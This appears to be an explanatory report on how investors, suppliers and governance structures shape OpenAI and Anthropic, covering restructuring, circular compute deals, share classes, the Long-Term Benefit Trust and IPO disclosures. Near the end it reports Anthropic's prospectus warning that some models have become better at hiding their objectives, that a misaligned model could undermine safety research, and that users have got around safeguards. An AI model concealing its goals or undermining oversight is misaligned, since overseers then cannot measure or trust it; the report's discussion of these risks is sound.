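The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI requires OpenAI Group's directors to consider only the mission on matters of safety and security. They may not weigh shareholders' financial interests against it, as they do on other matters.

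The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to reduce a model's risks, and can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but not on the company's. He may attend all the company's board meetings and must receive the information its directors receive. The Foundation must also give California at least 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control, a change of mission or a weakening of its special shares.

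These powers are substantial, but nearly the same people sit on both boards. OpenAI's *Our structure* lists eight Foundation directors, including Altman, and all except Kolter were also to serve on the company's board. The conditions required that, within a year, a second director serve only on the Foundation's board, but most would still serve on both. If the Foundation dismissed the company's board, its directors would largely be dismissing themselves. The rule about considering only the mission also depends on what counts as a safety issue. Directors could reasonably treat a decision about pricing or advertising as ordinary business.

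Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the Foundation's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). The board's one attempt to assert itself, in November 2023, failed, which arguably supports his view better than inaction would have. The campaign Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) cites 20 concessions and describes the result as contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but a substantial improvement on the original proposal.

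### What the nonprofit gave up

When the restructuring closed, the Foundation held 26 percent of OpenAI Group and Microsoft roughly 27 percent. Current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent. The restructuring also removed the caps on returns, including Microsoft's.

The Foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion, which implies a valuation of $500 billion for the whole company. The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to obtain more shares later at a set price. The warrant will give it significantly more shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after fifteen years.

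Under the capped structure, the nonprofit would have received all returns above the investors' limits, but only once those limits were reached. Now it shares in every gain from the start. It is better off if OpenAI does moderately well, but could be much worse off if OpenAI becomes as valuable as its founders once imagined, depending on how much the warrant adds. In *Built to benefit everyone*, board chair Bret Taylor (2025) emphasised the earlier money, writing that the nonprofit had gained "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives." He announced an initial commitment of $25 billion to health and to protecting society from AI's risks.

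Critics thought the nonprofit should have received a larger stake. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argued that a fair exchange would have left it with more than half of the shares, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified that the nonprofit had given up significant value in 2023 and 2025 without adequately assessing what it received in return. Musk's lawyers paid Schizer to testify, and his opinion assumed that they would prove their version of the facts. Microsoft's lawyer replied that the nonprofit's stake had reached an estimated $200 billion and asked what part of its mission it could not afford. Schizer answered that the nonprofit could have had more.

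Besides its size, the Foundation's stake is a problem because the Foundation is supposed to restrain the company when safety requires it, and a delayed release that lowers the share price now reduces the Foundation's own wealth. OpenAI says that ordinary shares align the Foundation's incentives with the company's growth.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, in 2024. He accused them of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves unjustly, and Microsoft of helping them. He asked the court to undo the for-profit structure and order $150 billion in damages, which would go to charity. OpenAI replied that it had never promised to remain a nonprofit forever, and that Musk had sued because he failed to gain control. Musk also had a commercial interest in the outcome because he had founded a competing laboratory, xAI, in 2023.

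After a three-week trial in Oakland, California, a nine-person jury took about two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it on 18 May 2026 and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. The court therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

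Law professors Murray and Andhov see the result as a sign of how hard it is to rely on private individuals to enforce a nonprofit's duties. The attorneys general have better legal standing, and California can take disputes over its agreement with OpenAI to a court in San Francisco.

At the trial, Brockman disclosed a stake in OpenAI worth about $30 billion, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Nadella said he was not aware of any full-time employees at the nonprofit before March 2026, or of any grants or research it had produced. The nonprofit was supposed to control one of the world's most important AI companies, but for years it apparently had almost no staff. Supporters of the restructuring could answer that it had little money of its own until 2025.

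### A record round and a delayed listing

With the caps gone, OpenAI raised $122 billion in early 2026, at a valuation of $730 billion before the investment and $852 billion after. SoftBank promised $30 billion of this, which would take its total investment to $64.6 billion and its stake to about 13 percent, according to SoftBank Group's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026). It agreed to pay in instalments and borrowed the $10 billion it paid on 1 July, according to SoftBank Group's *Execution of Follow-on Investment (Second Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026). SoftBank, OpenAI's largest recent backer, has to repay its lenders, which gives it a reason to want a high OpenAI share price and to eventually sell its stake.

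OpenAI had been preparing to list its shares in 2026, but in September Altman ruled that out. He told Fortune that recent events in AI safety made it "an ill-advised moment to go public" (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). AI agents had recently hacked several websites, and Altman said OpenAI had discussed pausing at new levels of capability to let safety work advance. He added that the company must be able to make decisions "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders."

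Safety may not have been the only reason. In June the New York Times had reported that OpenAI was leaning towards a delay, and that a top consideration was SpaceX's listing, after which its shares rose and then quickly fell. The delay is consistent with either reason or both. Altman's remark also suggests that he expected public shareholders to influence decisions about safety. Legally, a listing should make no difference to those decisions, because OpenAI's directors must already ignore shareholders' financial interests when they make them.

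The delayed listing made private money more important to OpenAI, but that money became harder to raise. In mid-September, investors proposed a valuation of about $1.2 trillion, while OpenAI thought it was worth at least $1.5 trillion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation*). By the end of the month, it was seeking $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion (Rao, 2026, *OpenAI hopes to raise $30B in new funding round*). In October, it lowered the valuation to $1.25 trillion, with Coatue, a crossover investor, and investors from the United Arab Emirates leading the round. *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* (Dina, 2026) describes the round as a bridge to a listing. OpenAI then cut its fundraising target to $20 billion.

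At the start of December, OpenAI had secured about $11 billion of the $20 billion it was seeking. A financial adviser said none of their wealthy clients had shown interest and described "lots of arm twisting" with existing investors, according to Financial Times reporting relayed in Faisal's *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (2026). OpenAI now expects to go public in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

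The reduced price was still almost 50% above the spring valuation, so investors were still willing to invest in OpenAI. But a company that needs this much money has to raise it often, and investors can press for new terms whenever demand for its shares is weak.

### Whether investors captured the mission

Murray and Andhov read this history as a victory for commercial interests. The board could dismiss the chief executive to protect the mission, but when it did, Microsoft and the employees forced his reinstatement within five days. Two years later, OpenAI removed the limits on investors' returns, after SoftBank had made $20 billion in funding conditional on new terms. Campbell described OpenAI as becoming less focused on research and more on products. The company also disbanded a team devoted to controlling very powerful AI shortly after Sutskever left in May 2024.

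OpenAI's defenders argue that the mission was impossible without investors' money, because a laboratory that could not afford large computers would have had little influence over how anyone built AGI. OpenAI ended its case at the trial with recorded testimony from McCauley and Murati, which its lawyers used to show that company leaders thought massive outside investment was necessary, according to The American Bazaar (2026). McCauley's testimony carries extra weight because she had voted to dismiss Altman. Nadella said that Microsoft had taken a risk on a laboratory that nobody else would fund, and that its return could have been zero.

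There is good evidence that OpenAI needed billions of dollars if it had to build frontier models itself. Campbell questioned in court whether it had to, saying that the computing power required for commercial products was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission." A smaller nonprofit could have studied safety or advised governments, though it would have had less influence over what the leading companies did.

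Even if OpenAI needed the money, it did not have to end the nonprofit's control to raise it, though it may well have had to end the caps. OpenAI had offered to give up that control and kept it only after two state attorneys general intervened. SoftBank still paid in full afterward, and other investors joined the $122 billion round a few months later.

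## Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia as both investors and suppliers

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI, it gained a claim on future profits and also a customer, because OpenAI agreed to spend much of the money on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Amazon and Google have similar arrangements with Anthropic. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, has bought shares in several laboratories that train models on its chips.

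A venture fund makes money from a laboratory only when the fund sells its shares. A supplier that invests in a laboratory also profits from what the laboratory buys, usually years before it can sell its shares, and may want the laboratory to train on its chips or sell through its cloud. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are also rivals to the laboratories, because they develop their own AI models.

### A circular deal in numbers

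In circular financing, a supplier invests in a customer that then spends money on the supplier's products. Suppose a chip maker pays $10 billion for new shares in a laboratory valued at $200 billion after the investment, giving the chip maker a 5 percent stake. The laboratory spends the $10 billion on the chip maker's products, which cost $3 billion to produce at a gross margin of 70 percent.

The chip maker has paid $10 billion for the shares and $3 billion for production, and received $10 billion. It has spent a net $3 billion in cash and holds a stake priced at $10 billion. Its accounts show $10 billion of revenue and $7 billion of gross profit. The share purchase does not reduce that profit because it only exchanges one asset, cash, for another.

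The table compares the chip maker with a venture fund that bought the same stake at the same price. It leaves out tax, overheads and dilution.

| Laboratory's later valuation | Value of the stake | Chip maker's gain or loss | Venture fund's gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles | $20bn | +$17bn | +$10bn |
| Stays the same | $10bn | +$7bn | nothing |
| Falls by 70 percent | $3bn | nothing | −$7bn |
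| Falls to zero | nothing | −$3bn | −$10bn |

In the last row, the laboratory's customers do not appear. The chip maker writes off its $10 billion stake, which turns a $7 billion gross profit into a $3 billion loss. If it had already made a second batch of chips for the laboratory and could not sell them elsewhere, it would lose another $3 billion. Its sales to the laboratory would stop, and its shareholders, who may have taken the earlier revenue as a sign of strong demand, would learn that the chip maker had supplied the money itself.

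This arithmetic understates the cost of the chip maker's stake if chips are scarce. If another buyer would have paid $10 billion in cash for the same batch, the chip maker gave up that sale and its stake cost the full $10 billion. The chip maker gets a discount only when it has spare capacity, which is also when outsiders have the most reason to ask whether demand is genuine.

### What the FTC found in the contracts

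In January 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition and consumer protection law, ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, to provide information about their partnerships. The FTC's resulting staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), describes the partnership contracts in unusual detail, but it often withholds the companies' names and does not assess whether anyone broke the law.

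By then Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic and Google $2.55 billion. Much of this money went back to the investors through cloud commitments. Anthropic had promised to spend at least $4 billion with Amazon and at least $3 billion with Google. One cloud company had said publicly that it made its investment and spending agreements separately, but internal documents suggested that several companies saw them as linked. One company listed a large cloud commitment first among its reasons for a partnership. Another noted that it faced little risk, because it could resell the capacity or use it internally if the laboratory ran out of money.

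**Revenue shares** gave the cloud companies a second source of income. According to press reports cited by the FTC's staff, all three partnerships included them, and they applied to some of the laboratories' revenue from selling access to their models directly. A supplier with such a share gains as soon as sales rise, even if the value of its stake does not change.

Exclusivity was strongest at OpenAI, which made Microsoft its only cloud provider in 2019 and renewed the arrangement in 2023. At least one partnership required equal treatment for the partner's cloud. The laboratory could not release a new model through its own service before launching it on that cloud, or keep substantially better models for its direct customers. Such a clause gives the supplier some influence over when a model is released, although it could delay a launch as easily as hasten one.

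Access to models helped the cloud companies compete with the laboratories they backed. More than one partnership gave the investor rights to some of the laboratory's core technology. One cloud company described its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model was competitive, and at least one planned to train its models on a partner's outputs. Satya Nadella said in November 2023 that if OpenAI disappeared, "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation." Those rights help explain why Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff that month was credible.

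**Consultation rights** were milder. At least one agreement let the cloud company's executives advise the laboratory, and at least one gave the company advance notice of important decisions. The information investors received may have mattered more than their ability to advise. One investor saw weekly revenue trends, and another described its partnership as a "multi-year crystal ball" for predicting AI's infrastructure needs.

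The laboratories gained a great deal in return, including discounts much larger than some of those the cloud companies advertised, help from engineers and a say in the design of new chips. The partnerships may have hurt smaller companies. In 2023 one cloud company wrote that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed short bursts of computing. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, warned in the announcement of the report that such partnerships could "create lock-in" and deprive start-ups of essential inputs. The FTC's staff did not try to measure this possible harm, and they had few documents from after September 2024.

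Capelouto and Gold's *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (2026) reports that the FTC opened an investigation in 2026 that covers OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The investigation reportedly concerns safety incidents and harm to consumers, not the laboratories' supply contracts. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the FTC sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic in October.

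### How the deals have grown

In the October 2025 restructuring, OpenAI agreed to buy $250 billion of Azure services from Microsoft, about eighteen times what Microsoft had invested in it by late 2024. Microsoft is no longer its only supplier. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), which counts contracts at face value, puts OpenAI's total commitments at $730.4 billion. That includes about $300 billion for the software company Oracle and, by subtraction, roughly $138 billion for Amazon. OpenAI has not published a prospectus, and most of these contracts have no disclosed cancellation terms.

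Nvidia's deals come closest to the worked example. In September 2025 it announced a non-binding letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages, as OpenAI installed at least ten gigawatts of Nvidia systems. In OpenAI's $122 billion round in early 2026, Nvidia promised $30 billion and Amazon $50 billion, so two suppliers accounted for about two-thirds of the total. Nvidia has also bought shares in xAI and Mistral.

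In November 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Microsoft up to $5 billion. Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of Azure capacity running on Nvidia chips. In a deal like this, the laboratory pays the cloud company and the cloud company pays the chip maker, so no single contract shows how money circulates among the three companies.

Anthropic's contracts are the best documented, because the company had to describe them in the prospectus for its November 2026 IPO. The table takes the contract terms from *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) and the revised minimum payments from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026).

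| Supplier | Investment in Anthropic | Anthropic's minimum spending |
|---|---|---|
| Google | $10.0bn under a March 2026 agreement, and up to $20bn more | $121.3bn through July 2033 |
| Amazon | $5.0bn under an April 2026 agreement, and up to $15bn more | $110.0bn through April 2036 |
| Microsoft | Up to $5bn, announced in November 2025 | $44.9bn through May 2033 |

Anthropic must pay these minimums whether or not it uses the capacity. It can end a contract early only if the supplier seriously breaches it and doesn't fix the breach, although it can also cancel parts of the Microsoft deal if the capacity is never delivered. Google's stake is capped at 14.99 percent and Amazon's at 12 percent, though each investor can waive its own cap. Both hold non-voting shares.

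The conditions on the additional money may influence Anthropic more than votes would. Amazon's money arrives in $5 billion installments that depend on milestones for computing capacity. Google can postpone some of its funding if Anthropic misses revenue targets. Anthropic says it has exceeded them in the past, but *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the targets are redacted in the published contracts.

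*Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Amazon has invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023 and valued its holding at $238.7 billion at the end of September 2026. That is more than twice the minimum revenue from a roughly ten-year cloud contract. In the worked example, profit on the chips partly offset the risk on the shares, but Amazon now stands to gain much more from its shares than from its sales to Anthropic. Amazon therefore has a strong interest in anything that affects Anthropic's valuation, which a delayed release or a serious accident could reduce.

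Some suppliers provide credit instead of buying shares. Broadcom, which helps Google produce its AI chips, has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's promissory notes in place of rent on chips. The notes normally carry 9 percent annual interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt each quarter. If Anthropic paid $1 billion of rent this way and left the debt unpaid for five years, it would owe about $1.56 billion.

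Anthropic also rents Nvidia-based capacity from SpaceX, the owner of its competitor xAI, for up to $120.5 billion through 2029. From early 2027, either company can cancel on 90 days' notice. PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) estimates that an emergency move to other capacity would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion. Amazon, Google and Microsoft cannot withdraw as easily, but Anthropic warns in its prospectus that they too might put their own computing needs first.

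### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Published totals for Anthropic's commitments range from $417 billion to $900.9 billion, mostly because they count different contracts. Anthropic left the total blank in the October version of its prospectus, so early readers had to add up the parts. These readers included Forlini (*Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, 2026), Kahn (*Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, 2026) and Mowshowitz (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). Anthropic supplied a total in November, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) gives the latest version.

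| Figure | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $417bn | Forlini | Capacity from several providers that starts in 2026 or 2027, for terms of one to twenty years |
| At least $475bn | Kahn | Future cloud purchases, with the SpaceX contracts at their maximum |
| $542bn to $567bn | Forlini | The $417bn, plus $125bn to $150bn for capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031 |
| Up to $750bn | Kahn | Cloud purchases and leases of chips |
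| Roughly $800bn | Mowshowitz | All compute commitments, without a breakdown |
| $900.9bn | EconoTimes | All purchase and lease obligations, mostly for compute |

Forlini describes the $417 billion as a deal signed on 31 December 2025, but one deal is unlikely to involve several providers and terms of such different lengths. It is more likely the total for leases that Anthropic had signed but not yet started. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports $321.4 billion of such leases at the end of June, so $417 billion may be a later count. Mowshowitz does not show how the $800 billion was calculated, but it may combine the $417 billion with the $389.9 billion that Anthropic had pledged to Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX, which would total $807 billion.

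Anthropic could avoid some of the $900.9 billion. The minimums for Google, Amazon and Microsoft come to $276.2 billion. AIStockWire puts Anthropic's total at $671.5 billion, of which it classes $441.7 billion as impossible to cancel in ordinary circumstances and another $218 billion as partly cancellable.

### How fixed bills create a need for revenue

Of the $900.9 billion, $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). At that rate, its annual revenue would be about $68 billion, slightly less than the obligations due in those twelve months. The obligations then average about $117 billion a year until the end of 2030. Anthropic wrote in its prospectus, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly."

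Anthropic is not about to run out of money. Mowshowitz estimates that it had about $131 billion on hand even before the IPO. But it has promised to spend much more than its customers have promised to spend with it. About 80 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use, and many of them can reduce their spending or leave at short notice. Kahn reports that its signed contracts for future sales totaled only about $10.8 billion in June. Anthropic has been offering discounts to customers who commit to spend a fixed amount over several years.

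Fixed bills also make delay more expensive. Suppose a laboratory rents $1 billion of capacity a month to serve a new model that will bring in $1.5 billion a month, and its safety team asks for three more months of tests. If the laboratory can postpone the rental, it loses $4.5 billion of revenue but saves $3 billion of rent, so the delay costs $1.5 billion. If it has to pay the rent anyway, the delay costs the full $4.5 billion. A fixed rental contract can therefore discourage further testing even when no investor pushes for an earlier release.

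The true cost would often be lower, because the laboratory could use the idle machines for research, older models or the safety tests themselves. A bad release could also drive away customers whose payments the laboratory needs. The contracts make waiting more expensive, but they do not prove that any laboratory has released a model too early.

Avoiding long commitments would not remove the pressure. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third. It attributed the change mainly to $5.0 billion of short-term compute, which costs much more than capacity under multi-year contracts, and to $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in December 2025 that the company could lose customers to competitors if it bought too little capacity and be unable to pay if it bought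 too much. He said Anthropic therefore plans around a low-growth scenario, near the tenth percentile of its forecasts.

### Vendor finance and real demand

Defenders of these deals can point out that vendor finance, in which a seller helps a customer pay, is ordinary. Car makers lend to buyers, and aircraft makers help airlines buy planes. A supplier often understands its customer's business better than a bank does, and may be able to reuse the goods if the customer fails. Selling shares to a supplier is also safer for a young company than borrowing, because the company does not have to repay the money.

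Vendor finance has caused heavy losses when many suppliers relied on the same optimistic forecast. In the late 1990s, Lucent and other makers of telephone equipment lent heavily to new network operators. When many of those operators went bankrupt, the makers lost the loans and future sales.

Anthropic's defenders can make a stronger argument from its sales. Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about twelve times what it was a year earlier, and more than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 over the previous year. Compute and infrastructure costs were equal to about twice revenue in the first half of 2025 and 55 percent of revenue a year later. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* reports that Anthropic rushed to buy capacity because demand for its coding and office products exceeded its expectations.

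Google's and Amazon's 2026 investment agreements would provide $50 billion if Anthropic drew every dollar, less than a quarter of the $231.3 billion it must spend with them on capacity. The deals of 2023 and 2024 were much closer to circular. Most of the money must now come from customers, other investors or lenders. This weakens the charge that the suppliers are creating their own demand, but it increases Anthropic's need for revenue.

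Some of Anthropic's revenue comes from its suppliers, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft also buy its models for their own use or for their products. Strong demand in 2026 is also not much evidence that demand will be strong in 2030, when many of these contracts will still be running.

If that demand fell short, the largest suppliers could absorb the lost sales fairly easily. Cape Fear Advisors calculate that Anthropic's yearly commitment equals 1.5 percent of Amazon's revenue and 2.1 percent of Microsoft's, but about 23 times the current revenue of Nscale, the British data centre company. Lenders are exposed as well. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* describes roughly $35 billion of debt for Google-designed chips, much of which Broadcom would support under certain conditions if Anthropic stopped paying. Google has made a similar conditional promise to support some of the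 data centre loans if Fluidstack, which supplies data centres to Anthropic, stops paying its rent. If Anthropic's troubles spread to Fluidstack, Google could both lose money on its Anthropic shares and have to support those loans.

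## Anthropic's attempt to take investors' money and limit their control

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. The company has taken investors' money from the start, about $141 billion by October 2026 according to Mowshowitz, but its founders have tried to keep investors from controlling it. Outsiders could see only part of the arrangement until 26 October 2026, when Anthropic filed the prospectus for its IPO and published much of the rest.

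### Five classes of share

Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), which contains its prospectus, defines the company's public benefit as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. In most public benefit corporations, shareholders elect the directors, but Anthropic splits economic rights and voting power among five classes of shares. The table draws on the filing and on Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026).

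| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| F (a single share) | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% on general matters, including directors the Trust does not choose | No |
| T (a single share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
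| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires them | Yes |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust has up to five trustees, who serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. In announcing the appointment of Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, Anthropic (2026) noted that trustees hold no shares in the company. One seat was empty in October, and the other trustees were Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs.

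Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* lists AI safety first among the trustees' fields of expertise, but critics see little AI safety expertise among the trustees. Before Stubbs joined, the business ethics professor Ewan Kingston wrote that the trustees' expertise seemed to cover foreign policy and economic disruption better than the danger of losing control of AI. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust still looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body."

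The founders' special share matters because they own only a small part of the company. Each has about 240 million Class A shares, for a combined 1.68 billion. That must be about 10 percent of the company, since the 846.8 million shares Anthropic put into a fund for public benefit are about 5 percent. Each founder has pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares, and could give away 98 percent without losing a say over the controlling vote.

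If public shareholders proposed a resolution urging Anthropic to release models faster, and every Class A share supported it, the founders could still defeat it by 50.1 percent to 49.9 by voting their special share against it. If no majority of the founders agrees on how to vote, the special share follows the split among Class A votes, so a resolution with 70 percent of those votes would pass with 70 percent overall. Public shareholders could therefore decide the outcome when the founders are deadlocked. Such deadlocks should be rare, because one side always has a majority when all seven founders vote yes or no.

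The special share expires after 90 days in which fewer than three of the seven founders belong to the company that holds it. Class A holders would then decide general matters, while the Trust, whose own share never expires, would still elect most of the board.

### Who could stop a delay

Before each release, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team looks for capabilities that could help cyberattackers, and the company may delay a model, restrict access to it or withhold it based on the findings. Chief executive Dario Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to proceed, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026). A board committee helps oversee safety.

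If Amodei chose to hold back a profitable model for three months, investors could not vote to stop him. Class A holders cannot outvote the founders, and Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares. A majority of the board could overrule Amodei or appoint a new chief executive, but the Trust elects that majority. On paper, then, the delay would stand as long as the chief executive and the Trust's directors supported it.

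The structure is weaker when the chief executive wants to release a model and others want to wait. The trustees cannot simply forbid the release, because Anthropic's prospectus denies them any authority over daily management or strategy (*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, Popular AI, 2026). *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that the Trust can stop company decisions, but for most releases it could do so only through the directors it elects.

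The one exception is when Anthropic wants to proceed mainly because its models would add relatively little to risks that other developers already create. Both the board and the Trust must then explicitly approve its assessment. Sharma asks who would make sure Anthropic obtained those approvals before going ahead.

The Trust also lacked a majority of the sitting directors shortly before the listing, because one of its seats was vacant. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), a post by a writer who uses the name loops, lists seven seats. Dario and Daniela Amodei held two, a director chosen by preferred shareholders held one, and the Trust had the right to fill four but had filled only three. As chief executive, Dario Amodei could break a tie, so he could have won a vote against all three of the Trust's directors if Daniela Amodei and the preferred shareholders' director had voted with him.

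Financial pressure can still discourage Anthropic from delaying a launch, even without a vote by investors. Google can postpone funding if Anthropic misses revenue targets, and most of the compute bills fall due regardless. Sharma suggests that before approving a launch, boards ask their finance chief to model whether a 90-day delay would cause a financial crisis.

A rough version of that test is possible for Anthropic. It has $70.7 billion of purchase and lease obligations due in the year after September 2026, or about $17 billion for 90 days. It had about $131 billion on hand before the listing, so it could pay those bills even if it earned nothing for three months, and delaying a model would not stop sales of older ones. The calculation leaves out salaries and other costs, but it suggests that one 90-day pause would not bankrupt the company. The harm would be lost customers, slower growth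 and a lower share price.

### Who could overrule the Trust

The Trust's critics have long worried that investors could abolish it. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that shareholders could apparently overrule or change the Trust under rules that Anthropic had not published. Fortune (2026) still wrote in June that a supermajority of investors could end the arrangement. The company's charter did not include this power in early October, so loops inferred that it must be in the trust agreement, which was then private.

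Insiders now appear to hold that power. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders to overrule the Trust if the employees join them. This protects the Trust from outside investors better than the old arrangement did, but protects it less from the people it is supposed to supervise. Employees also have a financial interest, since many own shares, and at OpenAI in 2023 the board lost mainly because staff threatened to leave.

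Outside shareholders who think Anthropic is ignoring the trust agreement will struggle to enforce it. According to Sharma, to sue, an investor or group must have held at least 10 percent of the relevant voting shares for a year, and must keep them throughout the lawsuit. Even if only half of the company's shares counted, a tenth of those would have cost about $87 billion at the first day's trading price. The trustees, the company and the founders have separate rights to enforce the agreement.

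By comparison, Delaware law lets shareholders of a listed PBC sue over the directors' balancing duty if they hold $2 million of shares. Such a suit is much cheaper to bring but hard to win, because the law protects directors who make an informed decision without a personal conflict of interest.

### What Anthropic told investors about danger

Anthropic devotes about 94 of the roughly 300 pages in its prospectus to risks, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic reports concerns, some from its own staff, that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" without proper safeguards. It also warns that its models write a growing share of its code and do more of its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that work. Some models have become better at hiding their objectives, which may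 make it harder for Anthropic to measure how well aligned they are.

Anthropic concedes that its existing safeguards "are incomplete" and that people have already got around them (ABC News, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, 2026).

Anthropic warns that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole insurance industry, could cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. Victims would bear whatever the company and its insurers could not pay. This affects investors' incentives because their own losses would be smaller than the public's, even at a company worth more than a trillion dollars.

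A long list of risks is weak evidence of candour. Companies list dangers in a prospectus partly because shareholders can sue over the ones they leave out. They also want a good price for their shares, which discourages them from dwelling on what safety might cost. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's filing plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Still, Anthropic does tell investors that it may delay or withhold models, and that Class A holders generally cannot change the outcome of a vote.

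Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that the filing covers AI's risks to Anthropic's shareholders but omits many of its risks to everyone else. Chakravorti compared the filing with a register of 103 AI risks compiled with the charity Oxfam. Anthropic mentions overreliance on AI once in the filing and never mentions the loss of human skills. These omissions are unsurprising because a prospectus exists to inform investors, but they mean that the public needs another account of the company's effects.

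### The company as its own judge

Delaware requires a PBC to report periodically on its public benefit, but the company can choose its own measures and does not need an outside auditor. In its *Public Benefit Report* (2026), Anthropic assesses itself against five goals, from solving the technical problems of AI safety to sharing AI's benefits with everyone. The report ends with comments from the Trust.

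Chakravorti's complaint that Anthropic's disclosures describe effort rather than results is a little unfair, because the report includes some concrete results, such as more than 33,000 serious security flaws that defenders found with Claude. But Anthropic chose the examples, and such successes cannot show whether the company took an unjustified risk with a new model.

Experts quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) say that Anthropic has wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, expects the real test to come when that benefit becomes costly. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, says Twitter's directors had to take Elon Musk's high offer even if they thought he would run the company badly, whereas directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed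 other interests. But that freedom does little to constrain directors who define the public benefit to suit the business.

### The promise to pause

Anthropic's most specific limit on its own commercial behaviour was its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks first published in September 2023. Under the policy, Anthropic had to have stricter safeguards in place if a model reached a certain level of capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. The original text, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind.

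The policy had some effect. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its AI Safety Level 3 safeguards, which include automated filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) says the policy pushed it to build these safeguards and that the burden on its operations was reasonable, so the company kept its promise in a case where doing so was manageable.

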